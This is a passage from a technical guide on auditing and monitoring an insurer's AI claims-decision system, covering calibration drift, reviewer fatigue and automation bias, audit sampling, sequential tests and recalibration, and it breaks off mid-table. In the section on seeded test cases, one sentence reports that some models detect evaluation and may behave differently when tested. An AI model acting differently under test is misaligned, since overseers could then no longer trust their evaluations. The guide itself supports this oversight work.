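An override rate near zero can mean that the system is almost always right or that reviewers approve whatever they see. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. Inattention is a plausible explanation, but these figures don't prove it, because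 "high risk" may be a fair description if far fewer than 18% of the other inmates reoffend.

Reviews of AI-written software show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews that 400 people on GitHub made of AI agents' code changes over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's period to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

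The researchers think habituation is the more likely cause, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that argument. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They accept that reviewers may have been right to approve more.

### Alert fatigue

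Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. The term "override" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Fatigue raises the override rate in hospital research, where a clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it, but lowers the rate in a decision log, where a reviewer overrides a decision by changing it.

The best-known measurements come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and overdue tests, and the median clinician accepted 19%. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the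 share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as the others. The response to six new reminders also did not weaken over the following months, although it should have if clinicians simply grew used to them. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit even accepted more of the reminders. The study compared clinicians instead of assigning them different numbers of alerts, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. Still, it suggests that an insurer should worry less about the length of a reviewer's day than about several alerts on one claim, or the same alert returning each time a clinic resubmits an invoice.

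Most of the newer evidence also indicates that large numbers of alerts do harm, though much of it is weaker. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four, and some staff had switched alarms off. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift dismissed more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. That result is based partly on the nurses' own reports.

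Such self-reports can mislead in either direction. In the hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff described less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so a manager who surveyed them would see little sign of a problem.

If reviewers are fatigued, the override rate in the log should fall as the queue grows. The insurer can check for this if it assigns claims to reviewers and shifts at random. Busy and quiet hours then have the same mix of claims, so a lower override rate at busy times has to come from the reviewers.

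### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer despite evidence against it. It can affect even a reviewer with a single case and plenty of time.

Reviewers can be much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong than when it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

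Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

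Time pressure has a less clear effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a limit that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate.

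There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. It may have made them worse, since the experts' answers in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition is a small sample. Across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammogram figures.

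Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, the researchers could not tell the notes of doctors with the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. That is reassuring for everyday use, but the researchers didn't plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

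Claims assessors who know the policies well may therefore do better than volunteers in an experiment, but the mammogram readers showed that expertise protects only partly. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, though professionals may misjudge their own habits.

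A high confidence score can strengthen the bias. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on ultrasound images of breast tissue, with an AI that was right 81% of the time. High scores raised the clinicians' trust and lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with the AI. All the clinicians completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced some of the results.

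If reviewers defer more to high scores, the override rate falls faster than the true error rate as the score rises. This can completely hide a loss of calibration. After the drift, 10% of the claims system's decisions at 0.95 are wrong. Suppose the insurer has reviewers check a sample of these decisions, and the reviewers, who can see the score, overturn only half of the errors. They record an accuracy of 95%, the same as at launch, and the score passes its calibration test.

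### Whether reviewers should see the score

Reviewers in the claims system mostly see cases with low scores, where the system is least reliable and independent judgement is most valuable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what to show people in this position. Their fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. People working without the AI did better on those 280 sentences. The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's output for them.

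Groups that saw the AI's judgement together with its confidence did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong, so low scores did not make them cautious enough. Where the AI was right, the group that saw only search results and quoted evidence got 79.3% of sentences right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. Where the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

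The evidence no longer helped when the researchers repeated the test with the same pool of people, who had become more practised. Showing them the full output, with judgements and confidence, lowered accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem on 122 low-confidence questions, where people who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted wrong ones more often than not.

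Other researchers have found a benefit from showing confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right in each of 50 rounds, with its confidence score as the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, because they learned to discount the score. But they were shown the right answer immediately after every round, and the scores were unusually informative. Reviewer 17 had to wait eight weeks to learn the outcome of claim 48213, and for most claims a reviewer never finds out.

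A well-calibrated score isn't always the best one to display. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to perform better when the displayed confidence was skewed. In an experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their answers. The paper also cites an earlier medical study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI confidence scores than with AI advice alone.

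For an insurer whose reviewers rarely get feedback, it is safer to show them the invoice and the policy clause and leave out the score, at least until they have decided. Either way, each log entry should include what the reviewer saw, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a verdict was independent or followed the score.

### Selective labelling

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases are labeled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers have long known the same problem as verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, they get a distorted estimate of the first test's accuracy.

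Systems that send only doubtful cases to people create this problem by design. In the data-labelling experiments of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), for example, the human label is known only for items sent to a person.

After the threshold cut, reviewers give verdicts only on the claims system's decisions in the 0.55 band. The insurer can't test the calibration of the other three bands, although they contain most of the errors. The hurried reviewers overturn 150 of 10,000 decisions, so if the insurer's dashboard counts all the others as correct, it shows an accuracy of 98.5% when the true figure is 81%.

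The override rate also depends on which cases are selected. If reviewers made no mistakes, it would equal alert precision, so cutting the threshold would by itself raise it from 43% to 50%. An override rate should therefore always be reported with the threshold in force, and compared over time only within one score band.

Reviewers can give some cases less attention even when they record a verdict on every one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists read all the images but spent 43% less time on those the AI had tagged as normal. Some of those images were probably easier to read. The shorter readings may also have been a sensible use of time, since the paper estimates that the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI if nobody had read the tagged images. But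 a label from a shorter reading is weaker evidence about the AI than one from a full reading.

The insurer's weekly random sample of 200 unreviewed claims solves the selection problem because it produces labels for every band, but hurried reviewers can still miss errors in the sample. If they find only 60% of the roughly 34 errors, they record about 20, and the alert set at 28 fires in about 6% of weeks instead of about 90%.

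### A first judgement before the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged criminal cases from witness statements. One group saw an AI's assessment of guilt before judging, and the other saw it afterwards. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. In a second experiment with 260 people, those who decided first also made better judgements.

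Most of the gain disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. In the first experiment, when participants could confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference could have been due to chance. The method also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Among people who judged alone, 35.1% got both of those cases correct, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's assessment first.

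Clinicians in another trial did about equally well whether they or the AI went first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. The trial was large enough to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, but not a three-point difference. The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

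These results are consistent if the harm from seeing the AI's answer early depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4 alone did at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so seeing its answer early did them little harm. The insurer's system is right half the time on the claims sent to review, so seeing its answer early is more likely to mislead the reviewers.

The reviewer's first judgement is also worth logging, even if the reviewer later defers to the system, because the system's answer has not influenced it. An insurer can store it in a separate field and test calibration against it, while still using the final verdict to decide the claim. The AI's opinion is independent too only if the AI has not seen the reviewer's judgement. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first,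 and in 3% when the AI had gone first.

A simpler change is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. If a review form requires one click to uphold a refusal but a written explanation to overturn it, that extra effort alone will lower the override rate.

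### Rotation and limits on cases per hour

There is little evidence that rotating reviewers helps. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend it so that no one person reviews too many of an agent's changes, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Neither tests whether rotation works. It is worth trying because the rise in approvals on GitHub followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the passage of time. But the benefit may be small, since Ancker and colleagues found that responses to new reminders did not fade over time. Periods of unassisted work would at least supply some labels that the system's answers have not influenced.

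Support for a limit on cases per hour is also indirect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every case to a person can be less safe than sending fewer, because each review tires the reviewer. Rosbach and colleagues' countdown made experts rely more on the AI, but Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients. To enforce a limit, an insurer would do better to measure the time between opening and closing a claim than the time from submission to review. While comments fell on GitHub, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in the queue.

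Limiting the number of reviews can let more errors through. In the claims system, 500 four-minute reviews take 33 hours and catch 150 errors. In the same time, reviewers who spent ten minutes on each claim would check 200 claims and catch 100 errors if they missed none. The slower reviews would give accurate labels but let 50 more errors through each week.

The insurer can avoid most of that loss by having reviewers slow down on only some claims. If they spend ten minutes on a random 50 of the 500 and four minutes on as many others as time allows, they check 425 claims and catch about 137 errors. After four weeks the insurer has 200 careful labels for the 0.55 band, enough to distinguish 50% accuracy from 70%. It has to mark those labels in the log and calculate accuracy from them alone.

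## Auditing the quality indicators

After the threshold cut, the claims manager can report fewer alerts, shorter reviews and a lower override rate. These figures are accurate, but 1,625 wrong decisions a week now pass without an alert. An auditor can find those errors only by having people check the decisions, including those on claims that nobody reviewed the first time.

The auditor also needs enough authority for the findings to lead to changes. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other American bank regulators, uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts with the independence and standing to bring about changes.

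### Reconstructing the history

The auditor first draws up a timeline of changes to the model version, prompt, type of score, calibration map, threshold and any rule that caps or suppresses alerts, since any of these changes could alter what a score or an alert means. The log should contain each change, but the auditor should still compare the log with records kept outside the claims department, such as software release notes and the model provider's invoices.

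Each calculation should then cover only a period in which the timeline shows no changes. If the insurer spent half a year at a threshold of 0.80 and half at 0.60, its average for the year was 1,000 alerts a week, but no week had 1,000 alerts.

An auditor can find an undocumented change by applying the threshold in force to every logged score and counting the alerts that should exist. If the scores from one week before the cut should have produced 1,500 alerts but the log contains 1,310, something suppressed the other 190. An auditor could have detected U.S. Bank's 90-day block on repeat alerts this way without being told about it.

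### Checking that the log is complete

An auditor who looks only at the log cannot see which entries are missing, so this check has to start from another record. The auditor draws 300 decisions at random from the insurer's ledger of payments and refusal letters and looks up each one in the log. If all 300 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of entries are missing, because if 1% were missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

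Entries may not go missing at random. If the logging software times out on long documents, the log will lose more disability claims than dental bills. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. The insurer's document reader, model and review screen may keep separate logs, and entries can disappear when software merges the logs.

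### Drawing the samples

The auditor draws one random sample from the alerted claims and another from the unalerted ones. For one week of the claims system, these might be 100 of the 500 alerted claims and 200 of the 9,500 others. The auditor should draw the samples personally, after the period has ended, so that staff cannot correct the chosen files beforehand.

The results need weighting because alerted claims make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the week's claims. Suppose 50 of the 100 alerted claims and 34 of the 200 unalerted ones are wrong. The unweighted error rate is 84 / 300, or 28%. The weighted rate is (500 × 0.50 + 9,500 × 0.17) / 10,000, or 18.7%.

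A below-threshold test like U.S. Bank's can show that the threshold is in the wrong place, but the auditor needs a sample drawn from all cases that raised no alert to estimate the total number of errors.

### Judging the claims again

The assessors who judge the sampled claims should see neither the system's answer nor the first verdict. Even with the log fields hidden, the file may contain a refusal letter or an appeal, so somebody else has to remove these documents. That person also has to shuffle the alerted claims in with the unalerted ones, so that an assessor cannot guess which claims looked doubtful. The assessors also need the policy terms that applied on the day of the decision, because if they worked from older terms they would repeat the system's mistakes and miss the drift.

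Assessors make mistakes too, and in the 0.95 band a 5% rate of wrong labels would look almost exactly like the drift. A second assessor, given only the information the first had, should therefore judge every claim on which the first disagreed with the system. The second assessor should also receive some claims on which the first agreed with the system, because otherwise receiving a claim would suggest that the system was wrong. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements.

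### How many cases the auditor needs

To test whether accuracy in a band has fallen from p₀ to p₁, the auditor needs about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

labelled cases. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power). For the claims system, the formula gives:

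| Logged confidence | Accuracy at launch | Accuracy after drift | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 75% | 90 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 60% | 140 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 50% | 610 |

These are approximations. With exactly 150 cases at 0.95, the auditor would conclude that accuracy has fallen if at least 13 are wrong, and the exact power is 75%. With 180 cases and a threshold of 15 errors, it is 81%. Smaller changes take far more labelled cases to detect, about 820 for a fall from 95% to 93%.

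The 200 random unalerted claims would include about 126 at 0.95, 53 at 0.85 and 21 at 0.70. Another 180 claims, chosen at random within those bands, would bring each band up to its number in the table. With the 100 alerted claims at 0.55, the audit covers 480 claims. At ten minutes each, a first reading takes 80 hours and costs €4,800. The sample is too small to detect the five-point fall at 0.55, but every claim in that band goes to a reviewer anyway.

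### Calculating the results and comparing them with the records

With 34 errors in 200 unalerted claims, the error rate is 17%, and its 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83/200), or about 5.2 percentage points. For 9,500 claims a week, that means between roughly 1,100 and 2,100 missed errors. Halving this range would take a sample of 800 cases, but 200 are enough to reject the manager's estimate of 975, which relied on the calibration test at launch.

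The share of errors caught is 250 / (250 + 1,615), or 13%. Allowing for chance in both samples, the 95% range is about 10% to 18%.

| Figure | Insurer's records | Audit estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all decisions | 98.5% | 81% |
| Alert precision | 30% | 50% |
| Errors outside the alerts per week | 975 | 1,100 to 2,100 |
| Share of errors caught | 19% | 10% to 18% |
| ECE | 0, from the launch test | About 0.07 |

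The insurer's first two figures rely on the hurried reviewers' verdicts. Even perfectly calibrated scores would give an ECE of about 0.02 by chance in a sample like this one, so the insurer's 0.07 indicates a real loss of calibration.

The share of errors caught includes every error that triggers an alert, even if reviewers don't correct it. The hurried reviewers overturn only 150 of the 250 wrong decisions they see, so the insurer corrects about 8% of its system's 1,875 errors. The auditor should report both the share caught and the share corrected, because a higher threshold would increase the share caught even if reviewers missed most of the extra errors, while better reviews would increase only the share corrected.

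### How each indicator can mislead

Any indicator in the monthly report can improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Participants in the NIST workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report named two reasons. A measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law), and people tend to look where data are easiest to get (the streetlight effect).

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can improve while safety worsens | Second indicator to check |
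|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | The average logged score | A new model or prompt produces higher scores for the same decisions | Accuracy on a random labelled sample |
| Alert count | How many cases meet the alert rule | Somebody lowers the threshold or caps the alerts | Error rate among unalerted cases |
| Alert precision | The share of alerted cases that are errors | Errors become more common in every band | Share of errors caught |
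| Override rate | How often reviewers change a decision | It falls because reviewers stop looking closely | Blind re-review of the same cases |
| Time per review | How quickly reviewers close a case | Reviewers approve cases without reading them | Share of planted errors that reviewers find |
| Input-shift statistics | How far current inputs differ from a reference set | Engineers replace the reference set with recent data, or the rules change while inputs stay the same | Accuracy by period on labelled cases |
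| ECE on random samples | The gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy and scores fall together, or the system logs the same average score for every case | Overall error rate and AUROC |

Organisations tend to leave out the last column because every indicator in it requires someone to establish the right answer for at least some cases.

### Sequential tests between audits

An annual audit could miss a problem for eleven months, so the insurer should also test the labels it collects each week. But repeating an ordinary test every week would raise too many false alarms. If calibration stays perfect and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance, so looking at the data early to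 decide whether to continue makes it invalid.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating the evidence as a bet. The insurer starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that accuracy in the 0.95 band has fallen to 90%. Each wrong decision in the labelled sample multiplies the money by 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. If the band is still 95% correct, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet has no expected profit. The chance that the money ever reaches €20 is then at most one in 20 (Ville's inequality), however often anyone checks. If accuracy really has fallen to 90%, the money reaches €20 after about 160 labelled cases on average, which is less than two weeks of the insurer's random sample.

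A long good period makes this simple bet slow. After 500 cases at 95% accuracy, the original euro would typically have shrunk to a small fraction of a cent, and detecting a later fall would take more than 500 further cases. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, deals with this by starting a new bet at every observation and taking a weighted sum. His monitor works as follows:

1. It turns each prediction and outcome into one number, the probability that the model gave to a result no higher than the actual one.
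2. It ranks this number among all earlier ones. If calibration has not changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. It bets on where the next rank will fall, based on where earlier ranks fell.
4. It gives the bet that starts at observation τ a weight of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), adds up the bets, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 20.

Farran tested the detector on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the rest. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 when the change began in one part of the data and spread. At 200 labels a week, that last delay would be almost ten weeks. An older method, ADWIN, did better on this test, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases for the same three kinds of change. But its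 guarantee does not cover an endless stream, so its false-alarm rate could rise with longer use. Four other common detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of streams at their default settings.

The monitor tests for changes in calibration, so it can raise an alarm even when calibration improves. It will not flag scores that have been wrong since launch, so the insurer still needs the launch test.

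Anytime-valid tests are less powerful than classical ones when only a few checks are planned. In a simulation for *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a classical test designed for five looks had 87% power, while an anytime-valid betting method had 69%. Under continuous monitoring, the classical test had 10% power and the betting method had 75%. An insurer that checks its labels quarterly should use the classical test, while one that checks after every batch should use the betting method.

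According to *Recipes for Calibration Checks*, an insurer can run a separate bet for each claim type and average the results without correcting for the number of tests. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) deliberately ignores the overall error rate. It takes the number of events in a month as given and tests only the calibration slope. A lender may want that in a recession, when defaults rise everywhere. The insurer would need a second monitor for the error rate, because an equal rise in the odds of an error on every claim would not affect the slope.

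The guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data can violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors of this kind raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecast streams, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor fires on clean data and checking whether successive cases depend on each other. The automatic response to the alarms also did damage in the deployed system, so someone should investigate an alarm before anything changes.

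### Seeded test cases

The insurer can also plant claims whose right answers it already knows in the reviewers' queue, give some of them wrong decisions, and measure how many of those errors reviewers catch. Suppose they overturn 60 of 100 planted errors and none of the planted correct decisions. The insurer can then estimate the system's accuracy on reviewed claims, which it couldn't work out from the override rate alone. With a recorded override rate of 30%, the share of wrong decisions is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. Because 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' success rate, the true share could be from about 43% to 60%.

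Sending a fixed set of claims through the system every week shows whether the system has changed. If the answers or scores differ, somebody has altered the model, the prompt or the software around them. The test doesn't detect changes in the policy terms, so somebody has to update the correct answers whenever the terms change.

Planted claims should resemble ordinary ones, since a reviewer who recognises them will take more care. The model may recognise them too. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when people were evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. The log must mark planted claims so that they do not trigger payments or enter the accuracy figures.

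### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels cost money, so it is tempting to estimate accuracy from the confidence scores alone. The simplest method is to average them. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a general framework of this kind. It works when the scores are calibrated. If decisions logged at c are correct with probability c, then

average accuracy = E[Y] = E[P(Y = 1 | C)] = E[C] = average confidence

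The third equals sign depends on calibration. Without it, the estimate is wrong by exactly the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. In the claims system, the estimate would still be 0.88 after the drift, when accuracy is 0.81. A more sophisticated formula would not help the insurer detect the drift, because the logged scores are the same before and after it, and any calculation that uses only those scores must give the same answer.

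The method does work when only the mix of claims changes. If 1,000 claims a week moved from the 0.95 band to the 0.55 band and each band stayed as accurate as before, average confidence and accuracy would both fall from 0.88 to 0.84. But the operator can't tell from the scores whether each band has stayed as accurate. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and colleagues in which confidence-based accuracy estimates got worse under natural shifts in the data.

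*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment* recalibrates the scores separately for each class before averaging them, because neural networks' confidence tends to be biased on rare classes. This could help an insurer whose refusals are rare. The adjustments must still be estimated from past labels, so they go out of date when the relation between scores and outcomes changes. Extra information about each case does not solve this problem. Dey and colleagues prove that with only unlabelled cases and a fixed model that predicts correctness, two populations with different accuracy at the same score can look identical.

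A small labelled sample is enough to correct the estimate. Dey and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to compare confidence scores, and the same method works for accuracy. The insurer averages the scores of all its claims, then adds the average of outcome minus confidence in a random labelled sample. After the drift, this would give about 0.88 − 0.07 = 0.81. The estimate has no systematic error even if the scores are badly calibrated, but good scores reduce the number of labels needed. The reduction would be small for the claims system because its scores separate right decisions from wrong ones only moderately well. Using the scores with 200 labels would give about the same precision as 220 labels alone.

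### Delayed outcomes, privacy and the cost of labels

According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. Waiting for appeals is particularly risky because recent decisions have had less time to be challenged, so they look better than old ones. The decision on claim 48213 was wrong from 6 October, but a report in November would have counted it as unchallenged. If the insurer uses appeals at all, it should compare groups of claims at the same age, for example by the share of decisions overturned within eight weeks.

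Delays also complicate sequential tests. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), multiplying the bets is invalid when forecasts look more than one period ahead, and one correction severely reduces the test's power. The insurer could have the same problem if a single court ruling settled hundreds of pending appeals at once. Having assessors judge a random sample within days avoids most of the delay, although courts would not always agree with the assessors.

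Blind re-review exposes medical invoices to more people. The auditor can reduce this exposure by working inside the insurer's own systems and removing names, which is already part of hiding the first decision. Rao and colleagues also note that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. Deleting the invoices after the audit protects claimants but prevents anyone from checking the assessors' judgements later. The insurer could still recalculate the calibration if it kept the score, threshold, model version and blind verdict without the claim number.

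At €10 a label, a weekly sample of 200 costs €2,000, or about €100,000 a year. The drift adds 675 errors a week, which cost €33,750 at €50 each. Correcting the problem one week earlier would pay for almost 17 weeks of sampling. This much sampling is harder to justify for a system that makes few decisions or whose mistakes cost little, so a smaller sample and a longer wait for a clear result may be reasonable there.

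### What official guidance requires

Few official documents require any of this. Article 72 of the AI Act will be binding. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The monitoring must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The article does not specify a metric, a sample size or a frequency, so a provider might argue that a chart of average confidence is enough, at least until the Commission publishes its guidance on monitoring plans. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement deployers, so the maker of a face-matching system may never see how its thresholds perform in real searches.

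The American bank guidance of April 2026 is closer to the audit described here. It covers comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring whether the model still performs as expected when products or clients change, and testing vendor models, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. Under the guidance, internal audit should generally judge whether this work is rigorous instead of repeating it. But the Federal Reserve document says that it sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it might not cover queries like the ones U.S. Bank capped.

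The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is also still collecting views. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked what metrics hospitals and manufacturers use after deployment, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they balance human review with automated monitoring. The FDA states that the request is not guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency's January 2025 draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still not final, but that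 finishing it is a priority for the coming year.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices. It contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to the law firm Katten (2026), the paper suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. That would matter to anyone who builds a device on another company's model.

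Rao and colleagues found the same uncertainty among practitioners. Their report draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It describes problems but does not set requirements. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring methods and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also left open how often to monitor, who should do it, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

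## Recalibrating the score and resetting the threshold

The audit of the claims system produced careful, independent labels for 480 decisions, and the insurer can use these labels to correct its scores. Recalibration fits a calibration map from the logged scores to the observed accuracy, without changing the model. It needs reliable labels, so the insurer can't use the hurried reviewers' verdicts.

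### Fitting the map

As in a calibration test, the labelled cases must be new to the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls them the calibration set. The three standard methods differ in how flexible the recalibration map is, and so in how many labelled cases they need.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T. For a system with two options, it divides the log-odds of each score, ln(c/(1 − c)), by T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. The method assumes that one correction suits every score. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), it leaves accuracy unchanged, because the same option still has the highest score.

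Platt scaling has two numbers, a slope a and a shift b. With ℓ for the log-odds of the old score,

new score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × ℓ + b))]

and the tester chooses the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) gives a proof that a and b settle on fixed values as the sample grows, if the cases are independent and correctness rises with the score. The curve can still fit badly, because nothing forces real accuracy to follow this shape.

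Isotonic regression uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to map each score to an accuracy. The map can take any shape that never falls as the score rises, which makes it prone to overfitting. A step in the map based on 50 claims at 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points, and *Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes Platt scaling as more suitable when labels are scarce. Isotonic regression also benefits less from more data, because ten times as many labels cut its fitting error to about a fifth but would cut the error of a two-parameter curve of the right shape to about a tenth.

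With unlimited labels, the three methods would give the claims system these scores:

| Old score | Accuracy after drift | Temperature (T = 1.4) | Platt (a = 0.83, b = −0.29) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
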